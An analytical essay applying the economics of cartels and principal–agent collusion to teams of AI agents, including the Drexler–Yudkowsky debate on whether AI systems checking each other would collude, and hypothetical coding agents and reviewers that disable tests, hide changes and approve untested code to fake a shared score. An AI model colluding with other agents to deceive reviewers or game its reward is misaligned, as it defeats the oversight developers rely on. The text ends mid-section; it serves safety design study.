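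Benndorf and Odenkirchen (2021) tested the prediction in a laboratory experiment in which participants played firms that set prices for identical products and held equal, non-controlling shares in each other. When the same participants met repeatedly, they colluded more with shareholdings than without, as predicted. Average prices also rose with the size of the shareholdings when participants faced strangers in one-off games, although standard theory predicts no effect in that case. Shared earnings may therefore soften competition even among people who don't expect to meet again.

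### When pooling weakens the punishment

In the price-setting model, competition wipes out all profit whether or not the firms share earnings, so pooling does not weaken the punishment for cheating. This is a special case. The economist David Malueg showed in 1992 that when firms choose quantities, owning shares in rivals makes cheating less profitable, but it also makes firms compete less fiercely after the cartel breaks up, which weakens the punishment.

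The three-firm market, where the collusive price is 6, shows both effects. If the firms pool part of their earnings, the figures change as follows.

| Share of earnings pooled | Gain from cheating once | Loss in each later round | Price after the cartel breaks up | Threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.00 | 3.00 | 3.00 | 0.57 |
| Half | 1.50 | 1.33 | 4.00 | 0.53 |
| 90% | 0.10 | 0.10 | 5.45 | 0.50 |

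The threshold is the gain divided by the sum of the gain and the loss. It barely moves because the gain and the loss shrink together, whereas the price-setting formula for three firms gives thresholds of 0.67, 0.50 and 0.17. But this helps buyers little. When the firms pool 90%, the price is 5.45 even without a cartel, so the firms hardly need one.

Pooling makes collusion harder with some demand curves. Malueg found this for convex demand, where the price falls steeply at first and then levels off as output grows. The effect can be small. In one of the markets he considered, the price is (1 − Q)^k, where Q is total output. If k is 10, two firms that pool 80% of their earnings need a δ of 0.48, compared with 0.46 if they pool nothing.

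Gilo and colleagues doubt that the reversal matters much in practice, because firms would not buy shares in rivals if doing so made collusion harder. That argument does not apply when a principal sets up the pool, since the agents did not choose it. De Haas and Paha (2020), in *Non-Controlling Minority Shareholdings and Collusion*, find that the reversal is more common than earlier work suggested. It is more likely when firms set prices for differentiated products, and when an authority detects and fines cartels. A fine falls on the rival too, so an owner with shares in that rival has less dividend income to lose by cheating. De Haas and Paha say that fines can produce a reversal even when firms set prices for identical products, but their formula implies that this requires an expected fine larger than the profit from colluding, in which case firms would not collude anyway.

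### Are stable coalitions and lasting cartels held together by the same things?

Levenstein and Suslow's *Cartel bargaining and monitoring* describes three problems that every cartel faces. Its members must agree on terms, including how to divide the profits. They must also stop each other from cheating and keep new competitors out. The core concerns the first problem, and the patience threshold concerns the second. Some conditions help with both, while others help with only one or help with one but worsen the other.

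| Condition | Effect on the core | Effect on self-enforcement |
|---|---|---|
| The agreement collapses if anyone breaks it | Makes more divisions stable | Makes cheating less attractive |
| Equal members get equal shares | Always stable if any division is | Gives the lowest threshold |
| The group grows | Helps if the game is convex | Raises the threshold |
| Equal members pool their earnings | None if they still divide the total equally | Usually lowers the threshold |
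| Members can cheat in secret | None, because the core assumes that promises bind | Raises the threshold |
| Two members can act together | May leave no stable division | Ignored, because the test considers one cheat at a time |

The core can include divisions that are too unequal to enforce. Suppose three price-setting firms have a profit of 36 to share each round, and a firm that leaves expects the others to compete with it until nobody makes a profit. Nobody can gain by leaving, so every division is in the core, including one that gives a member only 2. But a member that undercuts the others can take the whole 36 for one round. If the discount factor δ is 0.8, a member needs at least 7.2 every round to make staying worthwhile.

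A group can also be stable against members leaving alone but not against members leaving together. In the earlier game where any pair of agents can earn the full 60 and a single agent can earn only 10, the core is empty. An agent that gets 20 has no reason to leave alone, but two agents could leave together and split the 60. The group would therefore pass a test that looks only at individual cheating.

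The two problems also interact, because how the members divide the gains affects who wants to cheat. Pal and Petrakis, in *Asymmetric Passive Cross Ownership and Tacit Collusion*, study two firms that choose quantities, own shares in each other and bargain over the collusive profit. In this model, larger shareholdings always make collusion more stable if they are equal, but can make it less stable if they are unequal, depending on the firms' bargaining power. In their example, however, raising both firms' stakes by one percentage point moves the threshold only from 0.5134 to 0.5135. A more useful result is that a firm with a lot of bargaining power can gain by taking less than it could demand, because the other firm would otherwise cheat.

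So the claim that the same conditions sustain stable coalitions and cartels is only partly true. An honest team can rely on its principal to pay the agreed shares, and so can the three coding agents when they collude. Most cartels cannot, so they must give their members a reason to keep their promises.

### Would advanced AI systems meet these conditions?

One proposal for using very capable AI safely is to have several systems check each other's answers. This would fail if they all colluded, but Drexler (2019), in *Reframing Superintelligence*, argues that designers can readily avoid collusion. He says it is easier when there are few systems, when it can succeed without all of them, and when they have similar histories and goals. Repeated decisions that all the systems can observe also make it easier, as does every system knowing that these conditions hold. His 2025 restatement, *AI Safety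 Without Trusting AI*, adds free communication to the list.

Drexler argues that designers can reverse each of these conditions and often have practical reasons to do so. Several different systems will propose better answers than one. Different critics will catch more mistakes, and any one of them could expose a false answer. A fixed model that starts each problem with no memory gives more consistent results and can't reward or punish others for what they did on earlier problems.

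Most of these measures also make collusion harder in the repeated-game model. Adding members raises the threshold 1 − 1/n. Limiting agents to a single decision with no memory makes δ zero, and hiding their actions from each other delays or prevents punishment. Giving agents opposed objectives is the reverse of pooling their rewards, since one agent gains when another loses.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a prominent writer on the dangers of advanced AI, replied that this underestimates the systems. He argued that if twenty systems far more intelligent than people would all do better by cooperating, it is rash to assume that people can prevent it. Each system might model how the others reason and cooperate only with those it expects to cooperate in return. If that worked, the systems would refuse to cooperate with a likely cheat in the first place, so they would need no future rounds and the patience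 threshold would no longer apply. The systems also wouldn't need similar goals, as long as their goals were not exact opposites. People would be left out of the bargain because they couldn't model the systems well enough to take part.

Drexler replied that he had claimed only that some designs prevent collusion. To dismiss them all, a critic would need something close to a proof that every design fails, and appealing to how clever the systems would be does not provide one. On this point he quotes Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, who had written that the case for robust collusion "makes a lot of implicit assumptions". Yudkowsky accepted that some sets of systems would not cooperate, including perhaps fairly weak ones built with current methods. He doubted that such systems could do anything to protect the world from stronger ones built a few months later. Drexler thought they could,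 by helping people to plan and test defences in advance. This last disagreement was about how useful such systems would be, not whether they would collude.

Others in the debate questioned whether AI systems would side with each other. Systems with unrelated goals might have no more reason to ally with each other than with people, and systems that partly share human goals might prefer people. The reply was that each of two such systems would still rather take an even chance of getting everything it wants than let people shut both of them down. This gives them a reason to cooperate, but people might still offer them something better.

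Copies of the same model pose a more immediate problem because they may have no reason to betray each other, and one critic pointed out that nobody knows how to reliably give them one. Drexler would treat several copies as a single source of information and have different systems check them. He would also restrict what copies can tell each other and rerun them from saved states to see whether their answers are consistent. Restricting communication is difficult for agents that work over the internet, as the message board used in the Hugging Face attack suggests.

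Drexler is right that nobody has shown collusion to be inevitable. Whether his designs would work against very capable systems depends largely on how well different systems can predict each other with little information. Neither side offered evidence on this. His argument also covers only systems that follow his designs. A team of copies of one model that share a memory and a single score has few of his safeguards, and the shared score alone lets it sustain collusion without any patience.

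## When does a principal gain from letting agents share rewards, and when does it lose?

A shared score makes collusion easy to sustain, but it also gives each agent less reason to work. An agent that slacks avoids all the effort but loses only its share of what that effort would have earned the team. Economists call this free riding. *Moral Hazard in Teams* (Holmström, 1982) studies what an employer can do about free riding when it sees only the team's joint output.

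### Free riding in teams

Suppose each of the three coding agents can either work or slack. An agent that works gives up 10, perhaps in computing time it could use for something else, and adds 20 to the value of the program. All three should therefore work. But if they split the proceeds equally, an agent that works gets back only a third of the 20 it adds, or 6.67, so none of them works.

No other way of sharing the full proceeds would work either. If one agent slacks, the value falls from 60 to 40, and the company can't tell which agent slacked. To deter all three, it would have to cut each agent's pay by at least 10, or 30 in total, but when the agents share all the proceeds, their total pay falls by only 20.

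*Moral hazard in teams* (Border, 2004) proves a more general result. When agents can vary their effort by small amounts, no rule that always divides exactly the team's output among them leads them all to choose the efficient effort, even in a team of two. At the efficient level, the last bit of effort costs an agent exactly as much as it adds to output. Since any agent could be the one slacking, a small drop in output has to reduce every agent's pay by about the full amount of the drop. In a team of n, total pay would then have to fall about n times as much as output, which is impossible if total pay always equals output.

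Holmström's solution is a principal who doesn't always pay everything out. The company could pay each agent 15 if the program reaches its full value of 60, and nothing otherwise. An agent that slacks saves 10 but loses 15, so all three work, and the company keeps 60 − 45 = 15. Holmström sees this as an advantage of firms whose owners are partly separate from the workers over partnerships that divide everything among their members.

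The bonus also has weaknesses. An agent that expects another to slack has no reason to work, so everyone slacking is an equilibrium too. The company does better when the team just misses the target, because it then keeps 40 instead of 15. It could pay one agent 6 to slack and still be 19 ahead. *Moral Hazard in Risk-Averse Teams* (Rasmusen, 1987) shows that such schemes don't generally produce efficient effort when agents dislike risk. Among rules that pay out the full total, the one that works most widely for such agents is what Rasmusen calls a "massacre" contract, which punishes all but one of them when output is low.

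Motivating every agent can also cost the principal more than it is worth. *Multi-Agent Contracts* (Dütting, Ezra and colleagues, 2022) gives an example in which a project is worth 1 if it succeeds. The probability of success is 0.5 if one agent works and 0.75 if two do, and each agent's effort costs 0.25. When one agent is already working, the other raises the probability by only 0.25, so it will work only if it is paid at least 1 for success. To get both to work, the principal would have to pay 2 for a success worth 1, so it does better to motivate only one.

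### Paying a supervisor for evidence

An employer who can't see which agents are working can hire a supervisor to watch them. Tirole (1986), in *Hierarchies and Bureaucracies*, asked what happens if the supervisor and an agent make a deal.

The agent in the model learns how hard its job is before it starts. The principal sees the result, but not how hard the job was or how much effort the agent put in. The supervisor sometimes finds evidence of how hard the job was. It can hide evidence but can't forge it, and the agent knows what the supervisor has found.

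Suppose the agent needs 12 in pay to make up for its effort on a hard job and 2 on an easy one. The company wants the job done either way, so it has to pay 12 unless it has evidence that the job is easy, when it can pay 2. If the company has no evidence, the agent gains 10 on every easy job. An honest supervisor on a fixed salary would report whatever it found and save the company 10 each time it showed that a job was easy.

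But the agent would give up to 10 to have that evidence hidden, and a supervisor on a fixed salary loses nothing by agreeing. Some of the payment may be lost on the way, because the two have to disguise it. If 80% reaches the supervisor, the most it can get for hiding the evidence is 8, so the company must pay it at least 8 to reveal it. This is the coalition incentive constraint:

reward for evidence ≥ k × (agent's gain from hiding it),

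where k is the fraction of a side payment that reaches the supervisor. In Tirole's model k is 1, so the supervisor and the agent together must do at least as well when the evidence comes out as when they hide it.

How much the threat of collusion costs the company depends on the supervisor's attitude to risk. Suppose the supervisor can show that a job is easy one time in four, and will work for an average of 2 per job. If it doesn't mind risk, the company can pay it 8 for each piece of evidence and no salary. That averages 2 per job, the same as for an honest supervisor, so the threat costs the company nothing. If the supervisor insists on a salary of 2 as well, it costs 4 per job, while its evidence saves only 2.5, and the company is better off without it. Tirole's supervisor is in between, because it accepts an uncertain income but wants to be paid extra for the risk.

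Mookherjee's survey of this research, *Incentives in Hierarchies* (2009), describes another way to meet the constraint, by giving the agent less to hide. The company could ask for a simpler version of the job that costs the agent 7 if it is hard and 2 if it is easy. Hiding the evidence would then be worth only 5 to the agent, and the supervisor's reward could fall to 4, but the company would get less done. Mookherjee also points out that a supervisor can be useful even if the company can't vary the supervisor's pay, because the agent wants the company to know when a job is hard and so has no reason to suppress that evidence.

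Tirole shows that the principal loses nothing by considering only contracts that make side deals unprofitable. Nobody pays bribes under such a contract, but because of the threat of collusion, the principal still has to reward the supervisor more and gets less effort from the agent. Counting the bribes that investigators find would therefore understate the harm from collusion.

Tirole's result stands despite Wu's (2010) mistaken claim, in *A note on hierarchies and bureaucracies*, that the model contains an error. Wu argues that it is meaningless to set different wages for easy and hard jobs when the supervisor finds nothing, because the principal then can't tell them apart. But the wage in Tirole's model depends on the profit as well as on the supervisor's report, as Wu also says when summarizing it. Profit is higher on easy jobs, so the principal can offer a higher wage for a higher profit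 and let the agent decide which to aim for. The condition that Wu disputes only requires that an agent with an easy job should not prefer to produce the lower profit and take the lower wage.

### When rewards for evidence backfire

The agent in that model can't change how hard its job is, but supervisors often look for things the agent does control, such as mistakes. In an example from Tirole (1985), the working-paper version of the article, an engineer checks a sample of the pieces a worker makes. The principal sees only that the pieces arrive, and the engineer can hide faults but not invent them. If the pair's total pay falls when the engineer reports a fault, the engineer hides it and they share the gain. If their total pay rises, the worker makes more faults. Whatever the principal pays, it learns nothing useful, so it might as well not hire the engineer.

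That conclusion depends on side payments arriving in full. Suppose an AI coder loses 10 for each bug the reviewer reports, and avoiding a bug takes effort worth 2. If 80% of a side payment gets through, the reviewer can receive at most 8 for hiding a bug, so a reward of at least 8 per reported bug keeps it honest. A coder that leaves a bug in on purpose saves 2, loses 10 and can receive up to 80% of the reviewer's reward, so it gains only if the reward is above 10. Any reward from 8 to 10 therefore prevents both hiding and deliberate bugs. If side payments arrive in full, the reward would have to be at least 10 to prevent hiding and at most 8 to prevent deliberate bugs, so no reward prevents both. In this case, making side payments harder makes supervision possible as well as saving the principal money.

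Tirole argued that these transfers are seldom made in money, which would be evidence of a deal. His examples include defence contractors that hire the officials they have dealt with, and the French workplaces that the sociologist Michel Crozier described in a 1963 book. Foremen there usually sided with their workers and gave managers little reliable information. In return, the foremen had a quieter workshop, and workers blamed higher levels of management when things went wrong.

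Tirole gives two reasons why a supervisor would side with the agent rather than the principal. First, the agent knows what the supervisor saw, so it can tell whether the supervisor has kept its side of the deal, while the principal can't easily tell whether the supervisor has been loyal. Second, the supervisor and the agent often work together for longer than the supervisor and the principal do, since senior managers move more often. Tirole says organizations use outside consultants, anonymous referees and civil servants who change posts because these people have little time to build such a relationship.

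Two other remedies limit what the supervisor can do for the agent. One is to run the organization by fixed rules, even when the supervisor knows a rule doesn't suit the case. The other is to let the supervisor divide a bonus of fixed size, so that it can't praise one agent without taking money from another. The fixed bonus prevents the supervisor from colluding with the whole team at the principal's expense, but the supervisor can still favour some agents and share their gains.

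Teams of AI agents may develop layers of supervision that nobody designed. In *Avalon-M1* (2026), AI organizations trained on collective rewards typically began with every specialist reporting to the CEO agent, but CEO agents increasingly hired lead engineers as training continued.

### When side deals help the principal

Agents who work together often know which of them is slacking when their employer doesn't. If the employer pays them jointly, they can use this knowledge to keep each other working. The economists Yeon-Koo Che and Seung-Weon Yoo showed in 2001 that this can make joint pay cheaper than individual pay if the agents expect to keep working together.

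In an example similar to their model, two agents have separate tasks. Each succeeds 80% of the time if it works and 40% of the time if it slacks, and working costs it 10. The company sees only who succeeds, and it can't fine an agent that fails. If it rewards each agent for its own success, the reward has to be 25, because working raises the chance of success by 0.4 and 0.4 × 25 = 10. The company then pays each agent 0.8 × 25 = 20 on average.

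Suppose it instead pays each agent an amount w if both succeed. If each agent ignores what the other did before, w has to be 31.25, and the average cost is again 20. But suppose each agent can see whether the other is working and threatens to slack for good if the other ever does. Both succeed 64% of the time if both work, 32% if one does and 16% if neither does. With a discount factor of δ, working is at least as good as slacking if

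0.64w − 10 ≥ (1 − δ)0.32w + δ0.16w.

If δ is 0.9, a w of 21.55 is enough, and the average cost falls to 13.8 per agent. The agents partly motivate each other, so the company saves almost a third of its wage bill.

The same watchfulness undermines a scheme that makes the agents compete. Suppose the company pays 125 to an agent that succeeds when the other fails. If both work, this happens to each agent 16% of the time, so the company pays an average of 20 per agent and each agent's net gain is 10. If both slack, it happens 24% of the time and each agent gains 30. If they agree to slack, an agent that works instead gains 50 in that round, but only 10 in each later round if both work from then on. They can therefore sustain the agreement if δ is at least 0.5, in which case the company pays an average of 30 per agent for no effort.

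Companies still have a good reason to compare agents when the same luck affects them all. Suppose half the time the tasks are so easy that both agents succeed whether they work or not. The company then wastes money if it rewards each agent's success without comparing it with the other's result.

| When the company pays an agent | Average cost per agent if luck is separate | Average cost per agent if half the luck is shared |
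|---|---|---|
| When it succeeds | 20 | 45 |
| When it succeeds and the other fails, if they don't collude | 20 | 20 |
| When both succeed, if they ignore each other's past effort | 20 | 51 |
| When both succeed, if they punish slacking (δ = 0.9) | 14 | 35 |

Paying agents by comparing their results saves the principal nothing when their luck is independent, because one agent's result then gives no information about the other's effort. Holmström had proved this in general. In his model, competition is valuable only for the information it yields. When luck is shared, comparison is the cheapest scheme, but only if the agents don't collude. *Should They Compete or Should They Cooperate?* (Fleckinger, Martimort and Roux, 2024) surveys five decades of this research and finds that the best choice between collective pay and relative evaluation depends on the organization.

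Holmström and Milgrom (1990), in *Regulating trade among agents*, study side deals in which agents who dislike risk insure each other, for example by splitting their pay. Suppose two identical agents have results that depend on effort and luck, and let ρ be the correlation between their luck. A company that compares their results can cancel out some of the luck, which leaves each agent with risk in proportion to 1 − ρ². If the agents instead see each other's effort and split a joint payment, each bears risk in proportion to (1 + ρ)/2 for the same incentive to work. The joint payment is less risky when ρ is below one half. It reduces risk from 1 to 0.5 if their luck is uncorrelated, but raises it from 0.36 to 0.90 if the correlation is 0.8. The company gains when risk falls because it doesn't have to pay the agents as much to bear it.

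Insurance between agents does harm if they can't see each other's effort. Two agents who split their pay equally then have only half as much reason to work, and neither can hold the other to a promise to work hard. The company gets nothing in return, because a side deal that depends only on results it also sees can never give it anything it couldn't have arranged directly.

### Letting one agent hire the other

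*Decentralization and Collusion* (Baliga and Sjöström, 1998) describes a project in which an architect draws up a plan and a builder carries it out. The builder can judge the architect's effort from the plan, but nobody can see the builder's effort. The client sees only whether the project succeeds, and can't fine either agent because neither has any money. The client could ask the builder to report on the architect, but an architect who slacked would offer the builder a share of the fee to keep quiet.

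The client can instead pay the builder for success and let the builder hire the architect. Suppose the project succeeds 80% of the time if both work, 40% if one does and 20% if neither does, and the builder's effort costs 10. The model then gives these average costs for getting both to work.

| Arrangement | Architect's effort costs 10 | Architect's effort costs 30 |
|---|---|---|
| The client sees everyone's effort | 20 | 40 |
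| The builder reports honestly on the architect | 30 | 50 |
| The builder hires and pays the architect | 30 | 60 |
| Neither agent can see the other's effort | 40 | 80 |

When the architect's effort costs 10, delegation is as good as honest reporting. When it costs 30, the client has to pay the builder more, because the builder would otherwise save money by letting the architect slack. Delegation is still better for the client than keeping the agents apart. Baliga and Sjöström compare this with a 1993 result by the economist Hideshi Itoh, who also found that a principal can do better with agents who monitor each other and collude than with agents who work in isolation.

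Baliga and Sjöström find that the architect, rather than the client, should sometimes hire the builder. This works best when effort is a greater burden for the architect than for the builder and each agent's effort makes the other's more productive. A good plan makes the builder's work more likely to succeed, so the architect can motivate the builder with a smaller payment and keep the difference. This gives the architect a reason to work, even though the pair would earn more in total if the architect slacked. If the client could keep each agent's wages or reports secret from the other, asking for reports could work better than delegation, but Baliga and Sjöström doubt that the client could be trusted to run such a scheme honestly.

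All these gains require that the agents can improve the measured result only by doing the work. If the three coding agents can also raise their score by approving untested code, they earn the shared reward for that too. Each agent can see whether the others are going along with it, and they can enforce the cheating with the same threats that would have deterred shirking. Mutual monitoring makes a team better at earning its measured reward, which helps the principal only to the extent that the reward tracks the value of the work.

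Delegation also creates new opportunities for side payments. Mookherjee describes managers whose bonus is a fraction of their division's profit. If the fraction is 60%, a manager who overpays a subordinate by 10 loses only 6 in bonus. If the subordinate hands back 9 and 80% of that reaches the manager, the manager receives 7.2, so both gain at the company's expense.

### What colluders don't know about each other

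In Tirole's model, the agent and the supervisor know what they have to hide, but suppliers who collude against a buyer may not know each other's costs. They have to learn these costs before they can agree on what to tell the buyer, and each has a reason to exaggerate its own to get a better deal from the other. They therefore share the buyer's problem of finding out the true costs, much as bidding rings need a knockout to find out what the item is worth to each member.

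Laffont and Martimort (1998), in *Collusion and Delegation*, find that the principal can prevent collusion at no cost if it can deal with each agent directly and there are no limits on what the contracts can cover. Delegation can't do better in that case. Collusion can harm the principal if the contracts have to treat the agents alike. Delegation then helps because it puts one agent in charge, which changes how the two agents bargain with each other.

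Mookherjee notes that the model is narrow. It has two agents, each with either high or low costs, and neither agent's work is useful without the other's. It also assumes that colluding agents bargain as equals when both deal with the principal but not when one hires the other. It doesn't explain why a secret deal would follow the official hierarchy. The protection would be weaker for copies of one AI model, which may be able to work out each other's costs without asking.

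Whether collusion between suppliers hurts buyers depends on what the suppliers make. Suppose a product needs two parts that cost nothing to make, and buyers take 12 − p units when the parts cost p in total. If two suppliers each make one part and set prices separately, they charge 4 each, so p is 8. If they collude, they charge 6 in total, because each considers the sales that a high price loses for the other. The suppliers and the buyers all gain. But if both suppliers make the same part, competition drives its price to zero and collusion raises it to 6.

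Mookherjee reports a similar result for a principal who can deal with two suppliers separately or through a manager who knows both their costs. Under certain assumptions about those costs, the principal does better with the manager when the two inputs are complements, meaning that more of one makes the other more valuable. The principal does better dealing with the suppliers separately when the inputs are close substitutes. So a company loses more from collusion between two reviewers who check the same code than from collusion between two coders who write parts that must fit together.

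Side deals help the principal when they use what the agents know about each other's effort but the principal doesn't, and when the principal's payments depend on the agents' joint results. They harm the principal when it relies on one agent's report or result to judge another. The table applies this to agents who can make side deals or keep informal promises to each other.

| Condition | Effect of side deals on the principal | Reason |
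|---|---|---|
| Agents see each other's effort and earn joint pay | Helps | They keep each other working |
| Agents see each other's effort and their pay depends on comparing them | Harms | They can agree to slack |
| Agents see only the results that the principal sees | Harms | They insure each other and work less |
| A supervisor holds evidence that would lower an agent's pay | Harms | The principal must outbid the agent for it |
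| The agent who sees the other's effort hires it and earns a share of success | Helps | It has a reason to use what it sees |
| Agents supply complements | Helps | Each takes the other's losses into account |
| Agents supply substitutes | Harms | They stop competing |
| Agents can raise the measured result without doing the work | Harms | They keep each other cheating |

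## Which reward rules for AI agents would also stabilize collusion?

When a developer trains a team of AI agents, the learning algorithm gives each agent a number after every attempt at a task. This number, called the agent's advantage, measures how much better or worse the attempt went than expected. A positive advantage reinforces the actions the agent just took, and a negative one discourages them. Multi-agent credit assignment is the problem of choosing each agent's advantage when the team has only one score.

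### How training divides one score

The simplest rule gives every agent the same reward. *Recursive Collective Intelligence* (2026) compares this rule with two others on a single run of a team of language-model agents, in which two agents reported the same true finding and a third made only wrong claims. Equal rewards gave the third agent as much credit as the others. Rewarding each agent for its own successes counted the true finding twice. Shapley credit split the finding between the two agents that reported it and penalized the third for its wrong claims, and the credits still added up to the team's result. But a scorer can penalize only the claims it has identified as wrong.

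The Shapley value also takes a lot of computation. In a team of ten, each agent's value is an average over 512 possible coalitions of the others. *Who Gets the Reward & Who Gets the Blame?* (2025) proposes using it to train teams of language models despite this, while *Who Deserves the Reward?* (2026) uses a simpler method. It trains a planner and several workers to answer difficult questions, and bases part of each worker's reward on how much the score changes when the algorithm masks out that worker's contribution. The system averaged 32.56 on four benchmarks, compared with 30.81 for the best rival trained without this kind of credit.

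Researchers call this quantity a difference reward. *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (Garrido-Merchán, 2026) shows that it is one of the terms that the Shapley value averages, and that difference rewards need not add up to the team's score. In the earlier example, where a single agent earns 10, a pair earns 30 and all three earn 60, each agent's difference reward is 60 − 30 = 30, so the three rewards total 90 while the team's score is 60.

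These rules measure what each agent contributed. In *Stable and Efficient Shapley Value-Based Reward Reallocation for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Han, Wang and colleagues (2022) wanted a rule that would also give self-interested agents a reason to stay. They simulated 30 self-driving cars, each rewarded for its own speed and comfort, and credited each car with its Shapley value. The cars averaged 66.1 mph, compared with 64.1 under COMA, an older credit rule. They rely on the fact that a convex game's Shapley value is in its core. But in the driving game they prove to be convex, a coalition's reward is the sum of its members' separate rewards, so the Shapley value gives each car what it already earns and no added reason to stay.

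In many training problems the game isn't convex, and the core may be empty. Ji, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Cooperative Game-Theoretic Credit Assignment for Multi-Agent Policy Gradients via the Core*, therefore look for a division that comes as close to the core as possible. Their algorithm, CORA, repeats these steps throughout training:

1. It estimates an advantage A_C for each of many coalitions C. This is how much better than usual the team would do if the members of C took the actions they just took and everyone else behaved as usual.
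2. It makes each estimate with two separately trained networks and keeps the lower one, to avoid crediting a coalition with results it is unlikely to get.
3. It chooses advantages for the individual agents that add up to the team's advantage and give the members of each coalition C at least A_C − ε between them. It makes the shortfall ε as small as it can, with a small added penalty for unequal credit.
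4. It updates each agent's behaviour using that agent's own advantage.

Ji and colleagues give an example in which two agents both try a new action and the team does 5 worse than expected. Agent 1's new action alone would have raised the result by 5, and agent 2's alone would have lowered it by 5. If both agents get an advantage of −5, agent 1 learns to avoid a good action. CORA gives agent 1 an advantage of 2.5 and agent 2 an advantage of −7.5, each 2.5 less than the effect that agent's action would have had alone.

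The number of coalitions doubles with each extra agent, so CORA samples them. Ji and colleagues prove that the sample size needed to satisfy nearly all coalitions grows only in proportion to the number of agents. On five maps of the combat game StarCraft, CORA won more often than MAPPO and HAPPO, two standard algorithms that share one advantage among all agents. It also did better in simulated football and in most robot-control tasks, although HAPPO was slightly ahead in one.

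*Nucleolus Credit Assignment for Effective Coalitions in Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning* (Li, Cao and colleagues, 2025) presents an algorithm meant to split agents into small groups that each handle part of a task. Each agent has a network that estimates the value of its actions, and another network estimates what any coalition could earn if it chose its own actions. The algorithm uses these estimates to find the largest complaint of any coalition. It constrains learning to keep that complaint small, and adjusts the weight of this constraint during training. Because it never moves on to the second-largest complaint, it computes something simpler than the full nucleolus.

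On one of the hardest StarCraft maps, this method won more than 90% of battles. Of the four rival methods, one came close to 80% and the others never exceeded 20%. In a hunting game with eight predators and four prey, it learned quickly, but a rival called QMIX caught the prey in fewer turns by the end. Li and colleagues conclude that no agent has an incentive to leave its coalition, but this depends on their assumption that the nucleolus keeps its usual properties when agents learn coalition values as they go.

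Learning those values can be hard. In *Learning the Expected Core of Strictly Convex Stochastic Cooperative Games*, Tran, Ta and colleagues (2024) consider a principal that can test only one coalition at a time and sees a noisy reward. If each agent always adds strictly more when it joins a larger coalition, their algorithm finds a stable division in a manageable number of trials. It estimates several corners of the core, like those of the hexagon in the first example, and averages them. If the core is too thin, for instance a single point, no algorithm can reliably find it in a finite number of trials.

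Neither Ji and colleagues nor Li and colleagues test what their rule does when agents can raise the score without doing the task. The main experiments with the self-driving cars and with the planner and its workers don't test this either.

CORA's own example suggests how its reward rule could stabilize collusion. Suppose agent 1 is a coder that usually tests its code and agent 2 is a reviewer that usually approves it. The coder tries submitting untested code, which would raise the score by 5 if the reviewer approved it as usual. But the reviewer tries rejecting it, and the score ends up 5 below expectation. Rejecting the coder's usual tested code would also have lowered the score by 5. These numbers match CORA's example, so CORA gives the coder an advantage of 2.5 for skipping its tests and the reviewer −7.5 for rejecting the code. The Shapley value gives the same split. Under the crude rule,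 which gives both agents the team's full result, each would have received −5, and the coder would have become less likely to skip its tests.

### Contracts between agents

A developer can also let the agents decide how to divide the reward. In *Get It in Writing* (Christoffersen, Haupt and Hadfield-Menell, 2022), one agent proposes a contract, a rule for moving reward between agents depending on what each does. Any agent can veto it. If everyone accepts, the transfers happen automatically.

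They illustrate this with the prisoner's dilemma. Two agents each get −1 if both cooperate and −2 if both defect. If only one defects, it gets 0 and the other gets −3, so each is better off defecting whatever the other does. Suppose they sign a contract under which a defector transfers 1.5 of its reward to the other agent. If only one defects, each now gets −1.5. This is worse than the −1 the defector would get by cooperating, and better than the −2 the cooperator would get by defecting, so both cooperate. Letting agents give each other reward without a contract would not achieve this, because nothing would commit them to do so.

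Christoffersen and colleagues prove that agents maximize their total reward in every equilibrium without empty threats if one agent proposes the contract, everyone can see the full state of the game, and the contracts are flexible enough. The result can fail if several agents can propose contracts.

The proposer keeps the whole gain. In the team worth 60, suppose agents that reject a contract work alone for 10. The proposer can offer the other two 10 each and keep 40. This division isn't in the core, because those two could earn 30 together. The theorem only requires a contract that no single agent would veto, so it doesn't show that the team would survive if two agents could leave and sign their own contract.

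In the experiments, teams of two, four and eight agents played five games. In one game, Cleanup, agents eat apples that grow only if somebody cleans a nearby river, but cleaning earns nothing. A contract can pay an agent for each piece of rubbish it removes. In the three more complex games, agents trained to use contracts did at least as well as a single controller running every agent, except in the two-agent version of one game. In a simple investment game, the single controller sometimes did better.

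The theorem does not include the agents' principal, and the main experiments include no case where the agents' reward conflicts with their principal's interests. Price-fixing has the same structure as a prisoner's dilemma. In the three-firm market, a cartel member that secretly raises its output gains 4 in that round. If a contract makes it pay the others 5, cheating is immediately unprofitable, so the members no longer need any patience to stay loyal. An agent could also use a contract to pay Tirole's supervisor to stay silent. Unlike members of an ordinary cartel, the agents would not have to worry about broken promises or disguise their payments, because the contract changes their rewards directly.

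Agents can also tie their interests together more loosely. *Resolving social dilemmas with minimal reward transfer* (2023) describes schemes in which learning agents take stakes in each other's future rewards, exchange rewards with their neighbours or trade shares in a market. These stakes resemble the shareholdings that make it easier for rival firms to collude.

### A team that can fake its score

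In a hypothetical example, the same team does honest work that earns 10 for a single agent, 30 for a pair and 60 for all three. The three then find a way to add 30 to their score without improving the program, but it works only if all of them take part. Perhaps one coder can disable a test, the other can hide the change and the reviewer can approve it.

The team's measured reward is now 90, while its real value is still 60. The agents add 10, 20 and 60 as they join, so the game is still convex, and an equal split of 30 each is stable. This split is more stable than the honest team's equal split, because an agent that leaves now gives up 20 instead of 10, and a pair that leaves gives up 30 between them instead of 10. The core has also grown, from all divisions that give each agent between 10 and 30 to all those that give each agent between 10 and 60.

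This holds for any team whose honest work has a stable division. Write the measured reward of a coalition S as

v(S) = r(S) + g(S),

where r(S) is real value and g(S) is the collusion gain. If faking takes the whole team, g is zero for every smaller coalition, so a coalition that leaves can claim only what it could earn honestly. The agents can start from any stable division of the honest earnings and share out the gain in any way that doesn't take from anyone, and the result will be stable.

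Suppose instead that any two agents can fake the score, that doing so adds 40, and that faking it a second time adds nothing. A pair can now score 70 and the full team 100. To satisfy all three pairs, the payments would have to total at least 3 × 70/2 = 105, because each agent belongs to two pairs. Only 100 is available, so no stable division exists and the core is empty, as in the earlier game.

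A smaller gain would not have caused this problem. If any two agents can add g to the score, a stable division exists as long as

3 × (30 + g)/2 ≤ 60 + g,

so g can be at most 30. If any single agent can do it, the condition is 3 × (10 + g) ≤ 60 + g, and g can be at most 15. If it takes all three, there is no limit. The more agents a fake requires, the more they can gain from it and still agree on how to share it.

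Instability doesn't protect the company, though. If two agents leave and fake the score on their own, they share 70 while the third earns 10. The company gets 40 of real value instead of 60 and still pays for 40 of value that doesn't exist.

The credit rule also affects who profits. In the table below, the fake adds 30 and requires either all three agents or only the reviewer and the first coder. When only those two take part, the second coder is a bystander that does its work honestly.

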